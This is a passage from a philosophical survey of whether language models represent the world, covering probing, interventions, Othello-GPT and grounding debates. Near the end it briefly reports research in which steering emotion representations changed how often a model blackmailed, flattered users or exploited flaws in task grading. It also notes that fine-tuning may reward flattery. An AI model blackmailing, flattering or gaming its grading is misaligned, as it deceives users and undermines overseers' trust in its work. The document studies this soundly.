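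Dretske accounted for error by tying content to learning. On his account, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it, so it can be wrong later. For a language model, that period would presumably be training. But if passages about submarines already activated the state during training, its content would still be a patchwork of whales and submarines, and the text would still be at least as good a candidate as whales for what the state represents.

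### Maps of places and dates

Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea have developed accounts on which structure does some of the work. Suppose we can pair each internal state x with a thing f(x) so that

R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds

where R is some relation between the states and S some relation between the things. The states then have the same structure as the things, and the two relations can be of quite different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these patterns of joint activity to find the shortest way to a goal.

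Language models contain comparable structures. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places and events, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then trained probes to estimate each place's location and each event's date from these vectors. Because an activation vector contains thousands of numbers, a probe can fit almost any coordinates for the names it was trained on, so only its performance on new names is informative. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the estimates for new places in the 70-billion-parameter model formed a recognisable map of the world, and that the estimated dates put new events in roughly the right order. The results also held across different kinds of place, such as cities and landmarks, and when the prompts changed.

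Similar results exist for colours. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard set of coordinates for how people see colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. Text alone must therefore contain some information about which colours look alike. In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1. After examples from only the north and east, GPT-3 could also label positions in the south and west.

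A model that appears to have a good map on one test may not have a coherent one overall. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. A network may well learn enough local geography for its usual task without having anything like a single map.

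### When a match with the world matters

Structural matches are also easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, if any relation at all may count. Williams gives the example of a frog whose brain states happen to have the same pattern of distances as the asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog doesn't represent the asteroids, since they make no difference to how well it does. Most defenders of structural accounts therefore require a system to exploit the match, meaning roughly that the match must help explain why the system succeeds at something.

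Williams breaks this requirement into two parts. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between its states. If a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, the shades might match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours of neurons. There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between activation vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector at certain layers, and that adding the same vector when the model was about to name China produced "Beijing". In 37 per cent of cases, adding the vector had no effect.

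Second, the system's success must depend on how closely its states match what they are supposed to represent. This is again hard to establish for a system trained on text. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar sentences, so a network that had learned only how people use colour words would match the colours too. Its match with the colours would then be a side effect of its match with the text, and the same could be true of places and dates.

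We can often tell whether an internal state is about the world or about text by asking what would count as a mistake. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard yet, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but would correctly predict what people write. Williams proposes an experiment using cases where geography and common usage already differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs most common in text, and see which change improved its performance more.

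Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. They moved the activations for city names in two models away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at saying which country each city was in. Moving them closer helped slightly. This makes it less likely that the models never use the map. But they didn't make the comparison with patterns in the text. They also measured success by correct answers, although both models had only been trained to predict words, and Williams argues that success for such models should mean giving probable continuations. He concludes that language models may well represent the world by means of structure, but that the experiments so far don't establish it.

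### What training selects for

Williams's argument depends on what a model's task is, and theories of function offer a way to find out. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Shea have each used this idea to explain representation. Roughly, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off. For example, if natural selection preserved a state in frogs because it helped them catch flies, the state misrepresents when a bee sets it off.

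It is often unclear which description of the function is right. According to Neander, the state that makes a toad snap represents small, dark, moving things. On Shea's account of a similar state in frogs, snapping at such things was useful only because they were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that snaps at a dark pellet has therefore made a mistake on his account. The same kind of evolutionary history seems to support both descriptions.

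Some philosophers doubt that history should matter. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no history of selection, so on theories that require one, its states would represent nothing, although it would behave just as Davidson did. We could say the same of a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match a trained model's.

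Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection. The training algorithm keeps changes to the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference. They seem to be right, since what matters for these theories is that something persists because of what it does. There are at least three possibilities for what training a language model selects for.

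The first is predicting text. In pretraining, the algorithm tries to reduce

loss = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose that when "The capital of Australia is" occurs in the training text, the next word is "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, because the loss depends on which word comes next in the text and not on whether that word is correct.

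Some of a model's internal states may still have the function of tracking the world. Heart valves have the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because this helps the heart to pump. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that keeping track of physics would similarly help a model to predict the words in a physics textbook. Williams agrees that this could happen even in a model that has only been pretrained. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the true capitals and then work out what that person would get wrong. But it might also go straight from the wording to a likely continuation, and we can't tell from a low loss which of these it does.

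Fine-tuning gives a better argument that models track the world. Developers commonly train a second network to predict which answers human raters prefer, then adjust the language model so that this network scores its answers more highly. They often ask the raters to favour honest and helpful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models trained this way can have states about the world. Williams also thinks this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully. If the raters prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital of Australia, that fact helps to explain why the model gives that answer.

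But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they may also reward flattery. So the third possibility is that fine-tuning selects for pleasing raters. One way to decide is to ask what would have happened had the facts been different. If Australia's capital had been Melbourne, raters who looked it up would have rewarded "Melbourne", so their approval depended on the truth. But if raters shared a misconception about a subject, the model would have learned it. The function of a state could therefore differ from one subject to another. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems for which a computer program checks the answers. This checking doesn't depend on anyone's approval, although the training would affect states about code more than states about whales.

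The argument from fine-tuning has another gap, because pretraining has already produced most of what is in the network by the time fine-tuning starts. In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. That is plausible for states that affect the answers the raters see. But some states may persist only because nothing in fine-tuning caused the algorithm to change them, and that isn't selection. The argument also implies that a state could come to be about Canberra during fine-tuning without changing. People who think that content depends on history will accept this, but others will find it odd.

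All these conditions can also be met by degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some degree, and think language models meet them to a higher degree. This is reasonable, but it is about how closely a state resembles a representation, and doesn't help decide whether the state represents Canberra or the word "Canberra".

### The dictionary, the octopus and the body

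A well-known objection is that no amount of training on text could connect a model to the world. Stevan Harnad (1990) asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar words. He called this the symbol grounding problem and raised it for older AI programs, which worked by applying rules to symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how it also applies to language models. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary entries, because words with similar uses get similar vectors, but these similarities still seem to connect words only with other words.

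Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated the worry with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem empty. If the islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus won't know what to say.

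The first claim here is that the octopus couldn't give useful answers about something new, and the second is that its messages wouldn't be about coconuts. The first is hard to apply to current chatbots, which have read far more than two people's small talk and can give sensible advice about building a catapult. The second could still hold for them, because a parrot that happened to produce good advice wouldn't thereby be talking about anything.

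Goldstein and Levinstein reply that coconuts cause text about coconuts, and the text shapes the model, so there is a long causal chain from coconuts to the model's states. They also argue that a representation doesn't need to be an effect of what it represents. A drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and the storm that follows, yet the reading represents the storm. Finally, they suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about where the messages come from, as scientists do about particles they can't see. In support they cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state.

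This last result shows that a network trained only on sequences can learn about their hidden source. But the immediate source of ordinary text is people, so a model that inferred the text's source might represent writers and their opinions about coconuts. To represent coconuts themselves, it would have to make a further inference from the writers to the things they write about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers have meant by grounding. Four connect a word or a state to the senses, to other words, to what speakers have in common, or to a body of knowledge. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects it to the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the kind that matters but considers the problem unsolved. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, referential grounding requires a state to carry information about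 the thing, possibly by a long and indirect route, and to have been selected because it carries that information. They don't think depending on other people's words rules this out, since most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only that way. But they do think it matters that language models depend on other people's words for everything, while people do so only for some things.

The embodied version of the objection is that a text-only model lacks a body. It has never tasted an apple or picked one up, so perhaps nothing in it can be about apples. The reply is that senses and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about something. A network that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels. A language model that passes written commands to a robot gains nothing if another system controls all the movement and the results don't affect the language model's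 training. Recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different because their training combines images, language and movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some states in these systems persist because they help to choose actions that succeed. If they are right, Goldstein and Levinstein are too optimistic when they suggest that adding images to a language model largely answers the objection, because the model would also need the right kind of training.

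Supporters of the embodied version have a good answer to the point about quarks. Someone who has never seen a zebra can learn the word from a description such as "a horse with stripes", but only because they already know horses and stripes from experience. On this view, people can learn most words from other words once they have learned enough words directly, but a text-only model has learned none directly. The reply from *The Vector Grounding Problem* doesn't show that direct learning is unnecessary, because it relies on theories of representation that philosophers developed for animals, in which information and selection are enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the best theory for artificial networks may be quite different, and that the contents of a network's states may not correspond to human concepts at all.

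*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that language models understand anything. One answer is that a grounded state can be wrong about the thing it refers to, such as coconuts, whereas a state that is only about text can be wrong only about text.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

The objections so far have been about states inside a model, but people often make them about the words it produces. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways someone might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace the letters in sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to them. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano,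 because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that same false sentence. Everything of substance that he believes about "Peano" is then true of Gödel, yet he still refers to Peano. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, this is because he got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches with the word "beech", partly because they rely on others who can. Language models learn from text with the same history. If a word's history connects it to a thing, a model's words may refer to things it has no other contact with.

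Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that language models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word, as Luke does and the ants don't. Belonging may require an intention to use the word as others do. They point out that this intention can't be very demanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, but they leave open whether language models could have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that although Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, it doesn't follow that he could do so without intending to.

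Millière and Buckner describe two ways of doing without the intention. Koch (2025) argues that the intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a language model's design does the same, because developers build models to reproduce patterns in text. Pepp (2025) argues that repeating a name can be enough to pass on its reference. Both proposals need an explanation of how the ants differ from a language model. The difference is presumably that the ants' letters have no causal connection with earlier uses of the name, while the model's words do.

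Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with a view they call bibliotechnism, that language models are a technology for handling human text, like libraries and printing presses. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, and nobody thinks the photocopier meant anything by it. They argue that this view can also account for new sentences, which look like a problem for it, because even a very simple program that picks each word by how often it follows the previous few can produce new sentences that take their meaning from the texts it learned from.

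New names are harder to explain. A model asked for a picture made of typed characters may invent a name for one part of it and keep using that name. No earlier text used the name for that part, so the model had no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald think a simpler and more predictive explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, including an intention to use the name for that part. They count this as evidence that the model has them, at least for people who put some confidence in interpretationism. Pepp suggests the model may need only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. On either explanation, the name's reference doesn't come from the training text, so something about the model has to account for it.

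Even where inheritance works, it applies first to words. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of what words mean from the question of what internal states are about, and give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. So Mandelkern and Linzen could be right that the word "whale" in a chatbot's answer refers to whales, and it would still be undecided what the whale state is about.

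One could try to extend their argument to the state, on the grounds that it owes its role in the network to text that people wrote about whales. In that case, researchers could never find out what a state is about by examining only the network. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water" and use the word to refer to XYZ. If developers there trained a language model on texts identical to ours, it could end up with exactly the same weights as a model on Earth, and a probe would give identical results for both. Yet if the history of the text determines what the states are about, the model on Earth would have a state about H₂O and its twin would have one about XYZ.

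## How to show that the model uses a representation

A successful probe leaves open whether the model uses the information, and most of the theories of content in the last section require that it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and proposes an experiment for each. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural, if it meets these conditions:

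1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A pattern here means the set of activation vectors for many inputs. One vector carries no information until we know how to decode it. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and doesn't claim that they define representation.

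### A toy network with a spare copy

Suppose a very small network reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key" or "The keys", and chooses between "is" and "are". Its activation vector has only two coordinates, a and b. Both are 1 when the noun is plural and 0 when it is singular. The rest of the network computes

P("are") = σ(10a − 5)

where σ again squeezes a number into the range between 0 and 1. The coordinate b doesn't appear in the formula. An experimenter can now change one coordinate at a time while the network processes "The keys":

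| Change | A probe on b reads | P("are") |
|---|---|---|
| None | plural | 0.993 |
| b set to 0 | singular | 0.993 |
| a set to 0 | plural | 0.007 |

The probe on b correctly classifies every noun as singular or plural, so if half the nouns are plural, b carries one bit of information about grammatical number. However, changing b doesn't affect the verb, so b meets the information condition but fails the use condition.

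A better probe or more data wouldn't help in this example, because the probe already works as it should. Any claim that rests on probes alone has the same weakness, whether it concerns grammar, the location of cities, the truth of sentences or the group a user belongs to. Real networks may well contain spare copies like b, because each layer adds its results to the same list of numbers, and a result can stay there after the last layer that uses it.

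Interventions can mislead too. A researcher who has found only b might erase it, see no effect, and conclude that the network doesn't use number, although it relies on number completely. To avoid this mistake, Harding requires an intervention to reduce what every successful probe can read, provided that the probe is a plausible stand-in for how the later layers might read the activations. Conversely, a probe trained on both coordinates might weight them equally, so subtracting its direction would change both a and b. The verb would change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that b contributed.

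Researchers can test for misrepresentation by giving the network "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose that "cabinet", the singular noun next to the verb, leads the earlier layers to set a to 0, and the network chooses "is". If setting a to 1 produces "are", that is evidence that the error occurred because a misrepresented the subject as singular. Researchers can also induce an error by setting a to 0 for "The keys", where it was correctly 1. They predict that the network will now choose "is".

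The predicted effect of an intervention has to be specific, since almost any damage to a network makes its output worse. Harding therefore asks that the output change "in an expected way". If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, erasing information about grammatical number should bring the two closer to even. If the model switched to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, the intervention would have changed something about tense instead of number.

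Even if the test succeeds, a might represent that the subject is plural, or only that the next word is "are". A real model gives researchers more evidence, because information about a plural subject should also affect whether a later pronoun is "they" or "it". But to call any value of a an error, they also need to know what a is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions can't provide this standard, which has to come from a theory of content, usually one that appeals to what training selected the state to do.

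Yetman doesn't include misrepresentation among his conditions. He argues that the same map can lead to reliable success or reliable failure, depending on how someone uses it, so a representation's accuracy doesn't explain behaviour by itself. He is right about that, but we can say that someone is misusing an accurate map only if we know what would make the map inaccurate. The possibility of error therefore still seems to be part of the concept of representation, even if we don't need to test for it separately.

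### What a probe's score means

A probe is a learning system, so a high score might reflect what the probe has learned and not how the network organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical categories, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a category at random and kept it the same in every sentence. If "cat" drew category 37, it was 37 everywhere. Nothing about grammar connects cats with 37, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Then

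selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared a linear probe with one that had an extra layer of its own:

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The extra layer improved the real score by a tenth of a point and made the probe far better at memorising. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on the first layer than on the second, 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer may have scored higher because it makes individual words easier to identify.

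*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and under a mild assumption a model's activations don't lose any either, so they contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence does. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and one that has found structure in the activations, and researchers should use the best probe they can build.

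The objection is correct about the amount of information, but selectivity is better understood as a measure of how easily a simple probe can extract that information. This matters because the later layers have to extract it too. High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the toy network, for example, b has only two values, so a probe on b couldn't memorise random labels for hundreds of nouns and would have excellent selectivity.

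Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. To rule this out, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. These scores use the same scale as the earlier truth probes, on which guessing scores 0.5.

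### Ways of changing an activation

The most direct intervention is to run the model on two inputs that differ in the property being studied, such as "The key was" and "The keys were", and put the activation vector from one run into the other. Harding sees two difficulties with this. Outside simple examples, it is hard to find inputs that differ in only one respect. Researchers must also assume that the vector correctly represents the input it came from, which they can't take for granted when they are investigating the model's mistakes.

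Erasure works from a probe. If the probe reads a property along the direction w, subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The probe now gives the same reading for every input. Another linear probe may still find the property along a different direction, so Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a new probe, erase its direction too, and repeat this until linear probes no longer succeed. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022) in which erasing information about grammatical number made a language model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Here a real model passes the plural test. But non-linear probes can often recover a property after linear erasure, and erasing one property can disturb others whose directions overlap with its own.

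A third method keeps a probe fixed and adjusts the activations until the probe gives the reading that the researchers want:

h ← h − α · ∂loss/∂h

Here the loss measures how far the probe's output is from the target, and α sets the size of each step. Harding suggests adding a penalty whenever a step changes the outputs of probes for other properties. A researcher could then change the model's representation of "waltzes" from verb to noun in "John danced waltzes across the room" while trying to leave its representation of the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the model had wrongly classified the sentence as ungrammatical, and the change made it more likely to classify it as grammatical, then misrepresenting that word probably caused the mistake.

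No experimenter can check every other property, so all these methods need comparisons. One comparison is with a random change of the same size. If it does as much damage as the targeted change, the experiment provides little evidence about the property. Large changes can also produce activations unlike any that occur normally. Later layers may compensate for an intervention in an early layer, in which case the output could stay the same even though the model normally uses the information.

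### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment to combine these elements used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the network introduced in the last section. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to.

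Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time in the championship version, 0.01 per cent in the random-move version, and 93.29 per cent in an untrained network.

The error rate of 1.7 per cent mentioned in the last section was the best result for non-linear probes on the random-move version. The same kind of probe made errors on at least 25 per cent of squares when trained on a network with random weights. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control task, since the probe had the same capacity to learn in both cases. Linear probes made errors on more than 20 per cent of squares in every layer.

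Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If seven moves were legal, for example, they took the network's seven highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones that were missing. The average was 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The predictions followed the altered board even when no sequence of legal moves could have led to it.

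Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. They had been looking for black and white, while the network keeps track of which discs belong to the player about to move. Write m = 1 for a disc of that player's and m = −1 for an opponent's, and t = 1 when Black is to move and t = −1 when White is. Then

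colour = m × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted coordinates, so if m and t lie along separate directions, it can read either of them but not their product. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent.

The new description also made interventions simpler. Adding a single direction to the activations changed the owner of a disc and left 0.10 errors on average, while removing a disc left 0.02. These interventions induced errors with the predicted consequences, which is good evidence that the network represents the board in Harding's sense.

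However, the board doesn't account for everything the network does. From about move 30 on, correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. Changing the board still changed the predictions in late games, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to combine several methods, and a researcher who found one could easily mistake it for the only one.

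### A decodable board and a coherent game

A probe that reads every square correctly doesn't show that the network has a coherent model of Othello. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, and from then on the same moves are legal. A network with a coherent model should therefore accept the same continuations after either order. It should also distinguish two positions when some continuation is legal after one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose taxi experiment appeared in the last section, designed tests for these two requirements.

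The version of Othello-GPT trained on random moves did well at treating equivalent positions alike. The version trained on championship games did badly, although its highest-ranked move was nearly always legal. Probes can also read the board from the championship version fairly accurately, with errors on 9.4 per cent of squares in the best layer. So a network can have a decodable board and make mostly legal moves, yet fail to treat equivalent positions alike. The models trained on taxi routes also failed, often losing their way when the experimenters forced them to take detours.

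According to Millière and Buckner, evidence from other researchers suggests that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up the results of a large collection of learned local rules, some of which conflict. This is compatible with the network representing the board, since a person can also work out where a disc is by several rough methods and end up with a representation of it. But the local rules cast doubt on the stronger claim that the network has one consistent procedure for the whole game.

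There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out sequences of moves in advance to see which would win. This is not surprising, since it was trained only to predict legal moves.

### Prediction and memorised patterns

Othello-GPT only predicts the next move, yet it uses an internal representation of the board to do so. People often object that a language model has no need to represent anything because it only predicts the next word. This is another case of the redescription fallacy, which is inferring what a trained system does from its training objective. To support the objection, they would need to address how the model predicts.

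A language model can't literally work by memorising text and looking up what followed in similar cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and no model could store them all. Li and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation by training another copy of their Othello network on 20 million games, leaving out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The training data therefore excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's highest-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

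Yetman argues that look-up doesn't explain some of what language models do, and that representation is the only plausible alternative in those cases. Part of his reasoning is that representations explain why behaviour stays reliable when circumstances change. In an example he takes from Nicholas Shea, a squirrel finds its way to a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, that explains why it succeeds from all of them and gives us reason to expect it to succeed from a new one, which a list of its past movements would not.

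Language models show some reliability of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models on text where every verb came next to its subject. The models still chose the correct verb when many words separated it from its subject.

Sceptics can reply that a model doesn't need the exact sentence in memory if it can interpolate between similar ones. This explains some failures well. For example, models that solve advanced mathematics problems have wrongly answered variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, perhaps because the variations resemble a familiar puzzle with a different answer. But interpolation requires some way of determining which cases are similar. If a model treats "The keys to the old cabinet" as similar to "The dogs near the river" because both subjects are plural, something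 in it has to differ between singular and plural subjects. That would be a representation by Harding's conditions, provided that the interventions work.

So memorisation can explain a particular answer, but it isn't a general alternative to representation. A model may complete "Curiosity killed the" because it has encountered the saying thousands of times. Yetman's argument by elimination is also weaker evidence than an intervention. Even if a model isn't using a literal lookup table, it might be using rough methods that don't involve the representation a researcher has in mind, and only a direct test can show whether it uses that representation.

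### A mapping that could find anything

Interventions face their own objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Take a program that passes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states over those seconds are all different. Call them r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄". By this definition, the rock has passed through A, B, A, B, and so has run the program. If a definition like this is enough to make something run a program, then finding an algorithm in a neural network is not a discovery.

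The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. Putnam's definition covers only the four states that actually occurred, so it doesn't determine this. Interventions test such alternatives, so they might seem to solve the problem.

Work on causal abstraction suggests that successful interventions don't by themselves show that a model uses a representation. In this method, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following and map its variables to the network's activations. They then swap values between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under assumptions it considers reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping. The paper also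 tests language models with random weights on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible mapping they matched an algorithm for it in 100 per cent of swaps.

Suppose some activations record only which noun the network has read, and nothing later in the network depends on number. A flexible mapping could look up the noun in its own dictionary of singular and plural nouns, change the number when the experimenter asks, and translate the result into whatever activations make the network produce the desired verb. Every swap would work, even though only the mapping would distinguish singular from plural.

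The reply to Putnam therefore has to restrict the mapping as well as test alternatives. Researchers should fix the mapping before the final test, which should use new words and new interventions. This rules out mappings that merely list past cases, as Putnam's does. But it isn't enough, because a mapping that itself encodes English grammar will also work on new nouns.

The mapping must also be too simple to carry out the algorithm by itself. Harding proposes considering only linear probes and choosing the smallest among those that succeed equally well. Because the claim is that the network uses the information, the mapping has to be a plausible model of how the network's later layers extract it. Researchers should also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights and to randomly assigned labels. If it succeeds about as well in these tests, its success on the trained network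 is no evidence for the claim.

Finally, the changed activations should stay close to those that occur in normal use, and the change should affect several outputs as the hypothesis predicts without affecting unrelated properties. For grammatical number, it should affect pronouns as well as verbs. A mapping designed to force one of these outputs would be unlikely to get the other right.

These restrictions can cause researchers to miss a representation that exists. Researchers allowed only linear probes would have missed the board in Othello-GPT for as long as they were looking for black and white. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe passed a different test by doing much better on the trained network than on the random one. A network might also store something in a complicated form that its later layers can read but no simple probe can. Finding a representation under strict limits is therefore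 good evidence for it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is any principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. They may be right that no general rule exists, but researchers can judge particular cases by comparing the trained network with a random one.

### Representing fear and being afraid

A model can use a representation of a state without being in that state. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses what the results mean. Related emotions had similar representations, and the main differences between representations corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how agitated the emotions are. Strengthening or weakening these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it used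 blackmail, flattered users, or earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task was marked.

These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the representation, but they don't show that it feels anything. A novelist can write a frightened character's next line by thinking about what frightened people do, without being frightened. A language model has learned from much text in which people under pressure act rashly. If it represents the current speaker as desperate, that could likewise make rash behaviour more likely without the model feeling desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" and draw no conclusion about experience.

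Zare compares the findings with Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief-like representations and says that accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions. Fear can be out of proportion to the danger, but it isn't true or false. That seems right about fear itself, but a representation of somebody's fear can be wrong. If a model represents a joking user as furious, researchers could apply Harding's test by correcting the model's state and seeing whether the reply improves. Passing that test would confirm that the state represents an emotion, but would be no evidence that the model has one.

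Representing an emotion is harder to distinguish from having it when the emotion belongs to the speaker whose words the model is producing. Claude represents that speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and its representations of the speaker's emotion overlap with those the researchers derived from third-person stories. Someone could argue that a state is fear if it guides the model's behaviour as fear guides a person's, whatever else it represents. To accept this, Zare would want evidence that the state has coordinated effects on attention, memory, the assessment of situations and readiness to act. The interventions so far have shown only that it changes what the model does. Even a state with all these effects might not be felt, unless feeling consists in playing such a role.

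## Representations of human groups

Researchers have also looked inside language models for information about people, such as their age, race, religion and politics, and some conclude that models represent human groups. The word "represent" is especially ambiguous here, because it has everyday uses for groups that it doesn't have for nouns or board positions. For example, the thousand people in an opinion poll represent the electorate, and a film may represent the Welsh as a nation of singers. Someone who says a language model represents young Democrats could mean any of the following.

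1. Aboutness: an internal state of the model is about young Democrats. It is accurate if they are as the state represents them, for example if their opinions really are closer to those of older Democrats than to those of young Republicans.
2. Standing in: the model's answers take the place of young Democrats' answers, as in a simulated survey. They are accurate if the model gives each answer as often as young Democrats do.
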